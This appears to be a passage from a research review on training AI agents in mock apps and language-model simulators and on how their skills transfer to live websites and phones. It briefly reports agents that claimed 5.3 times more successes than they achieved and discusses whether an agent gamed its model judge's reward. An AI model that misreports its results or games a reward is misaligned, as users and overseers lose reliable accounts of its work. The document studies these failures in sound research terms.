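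The size of the advantage is uncertain. Wang, Wu and colleagues took the live scores for the starting model and the live-trained agent from the earlier paper instead of running the tests again. Websites had changed in the meantime, and they found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date and that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's. They left invalid attempts out of their own agent's score, so the three agents may have been scored on different tasks. On 128 information-seeking tasks from Online-Mind2Web that were valid for all three agents, the copy-trained agent beat the starting model by 15.1 points, a substantial gain but well below 23.4.

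The 3.4-point lead on Online-Mind2Web over live training is also within sampling error. The 7.1-point lead on WebVoyager is probably too large to be sampling error alone, but it comes from one training run of each kind. The two runs also used different tasks, so better tasks could explain the lead as easily as more reliable websites could.

In the last column of the table, an agent that gained more than 20 points on live sites gained less than one on new tasks in WebHarbor itself. This is puzzling because, although the tasks are harder and many require a login and a lasting change to the site's records, the agent had practised exactly that. One possible reason is that the reward came from GPT-4.1, which saw the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots, so it could have accepted attempts that left the database wrong. Another is that the state checks reject some valid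 solutions, as Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge may happen. The gain was 6 points, from 35.5% to 41.5%, when measured by a stronger judge that could also inspect the database.

Learning to do what GPT-4.1 rates highly is unlikely to explain most of the agent's improvement. It would inflate live scores on WebVoyager, which GPT-4.1 also judges, but the gain was just as large on Online-Mind2Web, which o4-mini judges.

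Live training lowered the agent's scores on WebArena and WebHarbor, perhaps because it offered little practice in logging in and changing records. The paper supports its claim that copies help most with such tasks by comparing the copy-trained agent with this weakened one. The copy-trained agent led by 13.3 points on WebHarbor tasks that involve logging in and by 10.8 on those that change the site's state. Compared with the starting model, it gained 2.7 points on the WebArena subset, or about six tasks.

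### Whether a copy can replace the original as a test

The same copies can show how well a score in a mock application predicts a score in the real one. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran four agents on live WebVoyager sites and on copies of them. All four scored higher on the copies, by 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, scoring 74.7% on the copies and 55.9% on the live sites. The researchers attribute the gap to outdated tasks and blocked access on the live web.

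The four agents finished in the same order on both versions. This helps a developer choose the best of several agents, but four agents would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24. The drop also varies too much for a developer to estimate an agent's live success by subtracting a fixed number of points from its score on the copies.

The copies are of limited use for testing the strongest models, because GPT-6 Astra already passes 86.7% of the new WebHarbor tasks by the state checks and 95.4% by the stronger judge. The agents trained in the experiments above were all much smaller models, so the transfer gains apply to agents that still had much to learn about ordinary websites.

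### Familiar sites and unfamiliar ones

The experiments that report scores both before and after training on copies differ in how live their tests were and in whether the agents had practised on copies of the test sites:

| Study | Test | Live? | Copies of the test sites in training? | Transfer gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | WeChat mini-apps | Yes | Same platform, different tasks | 5.4 |
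| Awadallah and colleagues | Four WebVoyager sites | Yes | Yes | 10.0 (over the control) |
| Chae and colleagues | WebArena-Lite | No | No | 6.1 and 9.7 |
| | Online-Mind2Web | Yes | No | 7.3 and 13.2 |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | WebVoyager | Yes | No | 21.0 |
| | Online-Mind2Web | Yes | Yes, for most sites | 23.4 |
| | WebArena subset | No | No | 2.7 |

The gains are positive throughout, but their sizes aren't comparable, because the studies used different models, amounts of training and judges. The more informative comparison is within WebHarbor. Its agent gained nearly as much on WebVoyager, whose sites were absent from the copies it trained on, as on Online-Mind2Web, where most of the sites were present. Its lead over live training was larger on WebVoyager. Most of what it learned must therefore apply to websites in general. (The starting model may have met some WebVoyager sites while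 imitating the 412 live rollouts, but the live-trained agent had the same start.)

A developer who wants an agent for one particular site may still benefit from copying that site. Awadallah and colleagues' experiment and the VeriEnv experiment on WebArena are both consistent with this, but neither compares a copy of the target with an equally good copy of something else.

The live tests provide the least evidence about the tasks that most need copies. On the live web, researchers avoid irreversible actions such as paying, booking or sending a message. Yao and colleagues did not let their agent make purchases on Amazon, and Fara-1.5's evaluation counts stopping before an irreversible step as a success on some tasks. None of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks needs a login, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 involves signing in. The WeChat tests come closer to covering such tasks because they include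 services such as food delivery, but they also show the smallest live gain.

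## Comparisons with environments simulated by a language model

A developer can have a language model write an application's replies instead of building a copy of the application. The model reads a description of the available tools, the transcript so far and the agent's latest action, then writes the reply a real program might have given. If the agent calls a function to put a burger in its cart, the model replies that the cart now contains one burger. That reply is the only record of the burger, because no program stores the cart's contents. When the agent later reviews its order, the model has to infer from the transcript what should be in it.

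A coded environment derives each reply from its state. A language-model *simulator* leaves the state out:

next reply = f(instructions, earlier replies, actions so far)

A state check therefore has nothing to read, and a model judge usually decides whether the agent has succeeded.

### Why developers simulate, and what can go wrong

A simulator needs no database, server or program logic. *CM2* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, uses simulation to avoid maintaining real APIs. It cites a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that simulates more than 20,000 tools. A simulator can also imitate services that are hard to reproduce in code, such as search engines. Wang, Xu and colleagues left these out of Agent World Model's coded environments, but a language model can write a plausible results page on almost any subject.

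Developers can also change the difficulty by editing the simulator's instructions. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, the simulator imitates a Linux terminal with 2 GB of free disk space. The instructions specify that a large software package should download normally and then fail to install because there isn't enough space.

The main drawback is that a simulator can respond differently to the same action, an objection raised in *AutoForge* (2025), which builds coded environments instead. This is a particular problem when GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If a burger is in stock in one attempt and sold out in the next, the difference in reward is partly luck. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reduces the problem by storing replies and showing the simulator its earlier answers to similar calls. With 16 attempts of about 10 calls each, it stores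 at most about 160 replies per task. Stored replies work best for facts that stay the same, since an old reply about the cart may be wrong once the agent has changed the order.

A simulated environment also has to run a language model at each step. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' training runs, each update uses 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns, so a simulator may have to write about 20,000 replies per update. A small database can answer the same requests with almost no computation.

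### How accurately models predict changes of state

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models predict what a tool call does to the hidden state. They ran an agent in EnvScaler's coded environments, recorded the state before and after each call, and selected 400 calls from 167 environments. For each call, the model receives the full state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. It must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. Because the original program has already run, ordinary code can compare both predictions with the actual results.

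The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the range of their scores:

| Changes caused by the call | Number of calls | State predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The near-perfect scores in the first row mean little because a model that always predicted no change would score 100%. On the calls that did change something, the models' overall scores ranged from 10% to 23%, or from 19% to 25% with their reasoning modes on. Scores rise somewhat in the last row because some of those calls repeat one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar.

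When GLM-5 simulated calls that should make five changes to the state, it gave exactly the right reply 90% of the time but the right state only 2% of the time. Placing a burger order could be such a call, since it might add an order, empty the cart, use up a coupon, lower the stock and award loyalty points. The agent might not notice that the simulator had got these changes wrong.

Some of the errors are serious. DeepSeek-V3.2 once replied that a task was already completed, although the state in its prompt listed it as "in progress". In another case, the call requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and the model added an invented analysis of Sony's. Other errors would hardly matter in training. One call had to update five fields after a user entered a security code, and Qwen3.5 identified all five but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. Values that depend on when the call runs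 appear in about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes.

The test is easier than real simulation in one way, since the model gets the true state every time and its mistakes can't accumulate. But the model must also predict log entries that an agent might never see, which makes the test harder. The results show that these models can't replace a database, but they don't rule out using simulated replies for practice.

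### Training in simulation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, tested this with a system called DreamGym. They took recorded rollouts from the target environments and had a language model explain why each action led to the next page. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to produce both the explanation and the page. This simulator also assigns rewards and generates variations of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

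The researchers compared this with training directly in three benchmarks, WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite. They call these the real environments, but all three are programs that hold their own state, so the comparison is between simulated and coded state. The table gives success rates in percent after training with GRPO, averaged over three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Agent's steps in the benchmark | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
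|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the benchmark | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| In simulation | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| In simulation, then in the benchmark | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

Simulation alone nearly matched direct training on WebShop and fell 5.5 points short on ALFWorld. It beat direct training on WebArena-Lite, but that benchmark is slow and hard to reset, so it is poorly suited to training. The most useful result is the combination in the last row, which beat direct training in 15 of 18 comparisons, including those with a second training algorithm, PPO, while using a sixteenth of the steps.

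The zero in the table refers only to the agent's own steps, since the simulator had already learned from rollouts in the benchmarks. Unlike the other agents, those trained in the simulator also had a supply of new tasks of suitable difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the task generator, success fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite, so much of the benefit came from the choice of tasks. A coded environment could adapt its tasks too, though each new task would need suitable data and a check.

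Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, did without a specially trained simulator. In their system, Simia, OpenAI's o4-mini writes the replies and judges the result, guided by the tool descriptions and one example rollout. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks that use one application, then tested it on tasks from OfficeBench that use two or three:

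| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in OfficeBench | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Judging from the percentages, the tests had about 51 and 55 tasks, so simulation's lead over the benchmark's own software is only two or three tasks in each column. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to better error messages. When a calendar entry failed, OfficeBench returned a short, fixed message, whereas the simulator returned one that gave the reason, an overlap with a lunch break. The agent could then correct its mistake and earn the reward. The simulator may have been better for training here because it was less faithful to the real software.

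Li and colleagues also used simulation to produce demonstrations. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote whole rollouts, including the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' replies, using a recorded rollout as a pattern. With equal numbers of rollouts, the simulated ones worked about as well as recorded ones on two benchmarks and better on τ²-bench. Writing a whole rollout is easier than simulating an environment because the model generates the actions itself and doesn't have to handle unexpected ones.

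### Search results that withhold the answer

*Qwen-AgentWorld* compares training in simulation with training on a live web search engine. The Qwen team trained its simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions, then used them to create about 1,000 fictional worlds where an agent practices searching. Each world has a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029 with real brands and made-up phone models. A database query supplies the correct answer to each question, while the simulator writes the search results and web pages. The agent can't answer from memory because the facts don't exist anywhere else.

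The agent has one tool that returns search results with short extracts (*snippets*) and another that opens full pages. The simulator is instructed to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so an agent that reads only the snippets will miss part of the answer.

The researchers trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter model, one in these worlds and one with the live search engine. They tested both on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent fills in a table with information from the web. Item F1 combines the share of the agent's cells that are correct with the share of the required cells that it found. After 60 training steps, the results were:

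| | Before training | Simulated search | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item F1 | 34.0% | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Searches per attempt | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Full pages opened per attempt | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The transfer gain from simulation is 16.3 points, and the training-source difference is −4.7 points, in favour of simulation. Both agents learned to search less often. The agent trained on live search also learned to skip opening pages, because real snippets often contain enough information. The agent trained in simulation had to open pages to earn its reward, and it kept doing so on the real web, where filling in a large table requires thorough reading.

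A more faithful simulator would have written more informative snippets and probably taught the agent to skip pages too. Fidelity is therefore a poor goal in itself, because an unrealistic environment can make an agent practise a skill it needs. The same habit could be wasteful elsewhere, since an agent that opens four pages to find one fact is slower than one that reads it in a snippet.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the snippets. A live search engine can't answer questions about fictional worlds, so the two agents must have trained on different questions, and only one of them couldn't rely on memory. The lead also comes from only one run of each kind. Shortening the snippets from a live search engine would test the explanation without any simulation.

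### From a simulated web to a real browser

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on ordinary web tasks in three rounds. One model wrote tasks that the agent could solve about half the time, a second simulated the pages, and a third judged the attempts. The paper then tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks, both in the simulator and in a real Chromium browser with working versions of the same pages. In the browser, a program checked the submitted form.

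| Agent | Simulated pages (model judge) | Real browser (program's check) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.9% | 25.6% |
| After one round | 78.0% | 31.8% |
| After two rounds | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| After three rounds | 79.3% | 44.4% |

Training raised success by 18.9 points in the browser but only 4.4 points in the simulator. In the WeChat study, by contrast, the agent improved more in the copies than in the live apps. The simulator's scores were too high even before training, because it accepted badly formed actions that a browser rejects and could show a value in a field the agent had never filled in. The agent took at least one invalid action in 132 of 450 browser attempts before training and in 67 afterwards.

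The simulator's scores overstated the agent's ability and understated its improvement. The browser pages ran locally, so the experiment left out most of the complications of live websites. It also didn't include an agent trained in the browser with the program's check as its reward, a comparison that would have shown how much the simulator's errors reduced performance.

### Better replies or better rewards

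All four training studies produced gains without a program that held the state during practice, so exact hidden state isn't necessary for transfer. It may still make training more effective, either because the replies are more consistent or because the rewards are more accurate. Agent World Model has the closest thing to a matched comparison. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 inventing the replies. The table combines these results with those of the reward comparison described earlier, averaged over their three model sizes:

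| Replies | Reward | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| Simulated | Probably a model judge | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Coded | Model judge | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Coded | Checking code | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Coded | Model judge that sees the code's report | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

The full coded system beat simulation on every benchmark at every model size. But most of that advantage disappeared when a judge scored the coded environments without seeing the database. Of the nine combinations of benchmark and model size, coded replies then did better in four, simulated replies did better in four, and the two tied in one. The exact state seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge reliable evidence.

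This reading assumes that only a judge scored the simulated attempts, which seems likely, since there was no database to inspect. The results also come from single training runs, and part of the BFCL gain comes from practice with an unfamiliar tool interface.

The replies may also depend on some record of the state, even an inexact one. In another of the Qwen team's experiments, ordinary simulated training lowered an agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 applications, from 32.4 to 31.5. The score was 36.1 after training with more detailed control instructions. On MCPMark, a test with real tool servers, the agent scored 21.5 before training, 24.6 after ordinary simulated training and 33.8 with the added instructions. The Qwen team concludes that a simulator needs a detailed starting state. But the added instructions also made the simulator introduce errors and withhold results, so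 the agent may have gained from harder practice instead.

A proper test would train matched groups of agents, one with coded replies and one with simulated replies, and score each group with and without access to the exact state. No study has done this, and none has added a third group trained on the live application, as Cao and colleagues did for their coded copies. The hardest combination to build is simulated replies with an exact reward. The fictional search worlds are close to this, since a database supplies the answers while a model writes the pages. But searching doesn't change the database, so they can't show whether the method would work for bookings and orders, where simulators make most of their mistakes.

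## Why performance can fall in real applications: theory and tests with added noise

When an agent does worse in a live application than in a mock one, its overall score doesn't show which difference between the two caused the failures. The WeChat agent's 6.7-point drop, for example, could have come from pop-ups, slow pages or buttons in unfamiliar places. Researchers can separate these causes by adding one complication at a time to an environment they control, then running the same tasks with and without it.

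### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the causes with a scheme from robotics. They attribute the performance drop to mismatches in observation, action, transition and reward. The burger order can illustrate all four:

- **Observation.** The order is in the same state, but the agent sees something different. In the live app, a cookie notice might cover the "no onions" box.
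- **Action.** An action that works in the mock app isn't valid in the live one. The mock app might accept "3 June" as a delivery date, while the live service accepts only "2026-06-03".
- **Transition.** The same valid action has a different result. In the mock app, "Place order" always works, but the live server may time out.
- **Reward.** The state check and the user want different things. A customer who asks for "a quick lunch without onions" may reject a burger that takes an hour to arrive, though the check gives it full marks.

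Liu, Chen and colleagues give somewhat different examples. Their action mismatches include tools with confusingly similar names, and their reward mismatches include costs and delays that a yes-or-no check doesn't measure. They class a rejected argument as an observation mismatch when the user's wording led to the error. In a study they cite, models often understood a Chinese request and chose the right tool, but entered a Chinese value where the tool expected English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% on English requests to 28.5% on Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%.

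The categories overlap. A pop-up, for example, changes both what the agent sees and what its next tap does. They are still useful for choosing a remedy. Moving the buttons around during training may prepare an agent for a new layout, but it won't help the agent meet a customer's wishes that the check doesn't cover.

### How small differences add up

Suppose the same agent attempts the same task in a mock app and a live one, and makes the same random choices in both. As long as the two attempts have been identical so far, the apps respond differently at the next step with probability at most e. (The response includes the new hidden state as well as the new screen.) The probability that the attempts are still identical after H steps is then at least (1 − e)^H. Identical attempts have the same outcome, so only the others can make the success rates differ:

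|syn(x) − real(x)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

Even rare differences can matter in long tasks. If e is 1%, the limit is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percentage points, for a 30-step task and about 63 points for a 100-step task.

The limit describes the worst case, in which every difference turns a success into a failure. Agents can often recover. In one experiment in *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), clicks and text entries failed at random 35% of the time. Agents took more than 60 steps on average, so the formula allows a drop of nearly 100 points, but their scores fell by about 8 points because an agent can click again.

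The value of e is also hard to measure. A live page never matches a mock page pixel for pixel, so counting every difference would put e close to 1 and make the limit useless. Counting only the differences that affect the agent's behaviour makes the limit more informative, but e then depends on the agent as well as on the two apps.

By itself, the limit gives no information about the best possible agent, because it only compares one agent's performance in the mock app with its performance in the live app. A better agent might use a feature that the mock app lacks, such as a button that repeats the last order, and reach screens that the first agent never saw. If the 1% figure held for every possible agent, applying the argument twice would show that, in the live app, the best agent for the mock app is at most 52 points worse than the best agent for the live app, which is too loose a limit to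 be of much use.

### The same websites with and without noise

Bai and colleagues used a coding agent to build ten websites, then checked the sites by hand and wrote 149 tasks. They ran eight models on every task in seven settings, one clean and six altered. Each task has checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, and the score is the average share passed.

| Setting | Checkpoints passed | Average steps |
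|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | 62 |
| Redundant and misleading page code | 49.8% | 64 |
| Rotated, resized and shifted elements | 45.8% | 64 |
| Actions that fail at random | 46.1% | 67 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 |
| Some buttons need a double-click, with a notice | 31.3% | 87 |
| The same, without a notice | 26.2% | 91 |

People passed every checkpoint in every setting, in about 7 to 10 steps, so the tasks remained possible. The double-click rule lowered the models' scores by far the most, even when the page explained it. But few real websites have such a rule, so this result is better evidence of how rigidly the models follow habits than of how much they would lose on the live web. Pop-ups and failed actions, which are much more common there, lowered scores by 11 and 8 points. Some of the double-click losses may also come from the limit of 100 steps, which many attempts must have reached.

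The alterations also made agents worse at recognising failure. In the worst case, they reported 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. A live application has no state check to correct such a report, so the user may discover the mistake only later, for example when an order doesn't arrive.

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with phone agents. It added 24 kinds of disturbance to AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 resettable tasks with state checks. Eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, each lost 13 to 36 points.

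Changes in appearance, such as larger text or a rotated screen, lowered performance most consistently. Agents tapped where a button would have been in the usual layout, missed it and tapped the same spot again. Repeating an action did help when a tap was lost or delayed, and these disturbances had the smallest effect for most agents.

Interruptions such as adverts and permission requests lowered scores by 2 to 30 points. Some agents closed them and carried on, while others treated the dialogs as part of the task and used up most of their steps on them. Some agents dismissed an interruption correctly but then failed a task they had completed without the interruption. Liu, Da and colleagues suggest that the interruption disrupted the agent's memory of its goal, though ordinary variation between attempts could explain some of these failures.

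Appearance mattered much more on the phones than on Bai and colleagues' websites, probably because the phone agents saw only screenshots, while the web agents also received each page's HTML code. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate different eras of web design. The content and tasks stay the same across versions, but the layout, code and some of the steps change. The success rate of the model Qwen-3 VL 8B ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across the versions when it read the HTML, and from 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with labelled elements.

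Changes to a site can also affect agents that store procedures for later use. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests such agents on 355 tasks in self-hosted installations of GitLab, Magento and WordPress. An agent learns a procedure in one version or theme of the software, then attempts the same kind of task in another. The benchmark presents both versions in three conditions: unaltered, with changed layout and page code, and with dialogs that block the page. Success fell under these changes, and the dialogs reduced it most.

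This study pairs real versions and themes of widely used software, so users have faced some of its changes. Chen, Zhou and Li also improved performance by having the agents choose among actions possible on the current page, without teaching them new procedures. The stored procedures were evidently still useful even when their next step was temporarily impossible.

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that includes noise but does not measure its effect. One agent plans a task, another builds a website for it, and a third repairs the site and adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. A fourth then carries out the solution in a real browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this test. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 75.9% of them and GPT-5.2 completed 59.5%. There are no scores for the same tasks without noise, so a failure could come from a cookie dialog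 or from the difficulty of the task itself.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues argue that results on their sites reflect real performance, because the leading models rank in the same order on another benchmark. But the comparison covers only three models, and for one of them it uses GPT-5.2 on their sites and GPT-5 on the other benchmark. The sites also have no servers behind them, so they can imitate a delay but not a live service whose data other people are changing.

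### Training on varied conditions

If noise lowers performance, developers can try adding it during training. This method, called *domain randomization*, comes from robotics. A robot trained in one exact simulation may fail when real friction or lighting differs slightly. Roboticists therefore vary textures, masses, friction and sensor noise between attempts, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range the robot has practised. They have used the method for drone flight and for a robot hand that handles a Rubik's Cube. For the hand, they widened the range of conditions as the controller improved.

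The training then aims to maximise an average over environments:

J(x) = average of success(x, θ) over randomly chosen settings θ

For the burger app, θ might specify the position of the "no onions" box, the chance that a tap fails to register and whether an advert appears. An agent that memorises one position for the box will do badly on average, so training favours reading the label. If taps sometimes fail, training also favours checking that the box is ticked. Both habits would help in a real app with an unfamiliar layout. Even unrealistic settings can be useful, as the search simulator with deliberately uninformative snippets showed.

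Variation should help most when one habit works across all the settings, or when the agent can tell which setting it is in. If two settings look the same but require opposite actions, the agent can only learn a compromise. Variation also gives no direct practice with differences that the developer left out. An agent whose payments always succeed during training won't learn what to do when a card fails, even if the button positions vary. Too much noise can also be harmful, because GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt at a task fails.

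### Noise in tool calls

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of noise and of training with it. The benchmark has 199 short tasks, each requiring a correct tool call, and 22 kinds of disturbance. Each disturbance is based on a published study or a reported software fault. These sources show that such problems occur, but not how often, so the average score isn't an estimate of performance in a live service.

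Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Adding tools with the same name as the right one, or a similar function, typically lowered it by 10 to 20 points. When the first call returned an error, such as a timeout, accuracy fell by about 30 points. The largest drop, about 40 points, came from misleading information about cost or speed. For example, a model might choose a tool with "Fast" or "Budget" in its name although its description listed a higher cost. Larger models weren't reliably better at handling errors or misleading information.

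For the training experiment, the researchers started from an existing recipe that trains Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 4,000 clean examples. They kept the recipe and replaced the examples with disturbed ones. The new examples included typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed calls. The table shows accuracy in percent, calculated from the published scores and drops:

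| Model | Clean | Typing errors and rewording | Duplicate or similar tools | Misleading cost or speed | First call fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean examples | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, disturbed examples | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

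Training with noise made the model much better at handling misleading information without reducing its accuracy on clean tests. It didn't improve the model's handling of duplicate tools, although the training included them. The model also became better at recovering from failed calls, even though its training included none. After an error, the model trained on clean examples gave up and replied in text in 380 test cases, compared with 240 for the model trained with noise. The noise-trained model made slightly more wrong calls, 462 instead of 428, but failed less often overall.

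Developers who train a model only by imitation of clean demonstrations risk weakening its ability to recover from errors. Before imitation training, the model recovered from a failed first call in 37.1% of cases, but afterwards it almost never did. Reinforcement learning on clean examples also seems to have weakened this ability, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of noise prepares a model for another. Training only with typing errors, rewording and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%.

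The test of failed calls mainly measures persistence. Every first call fails, and the model earns full credit for retrying with the right tool, even after an authorisation error that a second attempt might not fix. In a live application, retrying can also do harm. If "Place order" times out, the server may already have recorded the burger order, and pressing the button again could buy a second burger. A careful agent would check its order history before retrying. A mock app could teach this by sometimes saving the order before returning a timeout, then checking that exactly one new order exists.

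The experiment used one small model, one training run per set of examples, and tasks that need only a single correct call. It shows that noise in training can help with tool use, but the results might differ on longer tasks, where an agent has more chances both to make errors that accumulate and to recover from them.

### Training on several versions of a site

Ishmam and Marino varied the website instead of adding errors. A model drafted a plan for each training task, and people refined it without tying it to a particular design. A stronger model then followed the plan in every version of the site. This produced 757 successful demonstrations from 768 attempts. The researchers then trained Qwen-3 4B to imitate demonstrations from one version or from five, keeping the sixth for testing. The table shows success rates in percent:

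| Training | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 6 (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on a single version made the agent worse on the unseen version than it was before training. The agent trained on version 1 also did steadily worse from version 2 to version 5, as the design became less like version 1. Training on five versions raised the agent's score on the unseen version by 6.7 points.

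However, the agent trained on five versions apparently had about five times as many demonstrations, so variety may not explain all of its advantage. It also beat the single-version agents on the versions they had trained on, by 8.7 points on version 1 and 10.9 on version 5. On the unseen version, it led one of them by 11.9 points and the other by 16.8. The extra demonstrations could explain much of that lead, with variety adding something more. Comparing agents trained on the same number of demonstrations, drawn from either one version or five, would settle the question.

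The results also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 26.2% on the unseen version after training on the other five. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length slipped from 29.5% to 27.9% with the same training. Its score fell further, to 13.3% and 15.9%, after training on single versions, so training on five versions avoided most of the drop.

### Why Alibaba trained on physical phones

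Some complications of real apps are hard to reproduce in a mock app. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI team, gives this as the main reason for training an agent partly on physical phones. Apps and their content change over time, networks fail, and permission requests and CAPTCHAs interrupt the agent. The team considers the problem especially severe in China, where large apps combine many services and have crowded screens and frequent pop-ups.

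The team used more than 100 phones and over 150 apps, and ran up to 10,000 simulated environments at once. Each phone can run several apps on separate virtual screens, which increased the number of rollouts about twentyfold. A scheduler tracks the condition of every device, account and network connection, and moves tasks away from those that fail. The agent can ask for missing information or approval for a sensitive action, and hands over control when a step such as a CAPTCHA needs a person.

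The team can't access the live apps' databases, so it uses a vision-language model to classify each whole rollout from the phones as a success, a mistake by the agent or a fault outside the agent's control. The last category matters for training because a network failure could otherwise make correct actions look wrong. The team uses confirmed faults to repair the system and keeps validated rollouts for training.

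Five models judge each attempt by majority vote. Their verdict matched that of human experts on 92.8% of 666 attempts. The team's own benchmark, MobileWorld-Real, has 409 tasks in 104 live apps. Qwen-UI-Agent completed 92.2% of them, compared with 88.7% for Seed 2.1 Pro, the next-best model, and 85.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 3.5-point lead over Seed is smaller than the judges' 7.2% error rate, though errors that affect both agents equally would cancel out.

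These comparisons don't show how much the phones contributed, because the models also differ in size, data and training methods. Measuring this would require a second copy of Qwen-UI-Agent with the same amount of training, all in simulated environments.

The report's scores support its claim that success in simulation can be a poor guide to success on a phone. On MobileWorld, a resettable benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter version of GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 43.9% of tasks and UI-Venus-1.5 completed 17.1%. On the live phones they scored almost the same, at 32.4% and 33.0%. A developer comparing the two models by their simulated scores would have expected a large difference. The two benchmarks have different tasks, however, so the scores don't measure a drop in performance.

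The live scores leave out attempts that failed because of the environment, such as those stopped by an expired login, a CAPTCHA or a network fault. This is a fair way to compare agents, since the agents didn't cause these failures. But it also removes some of the conditions that led the team to use real phones, and the failures still leave the user's task undone.
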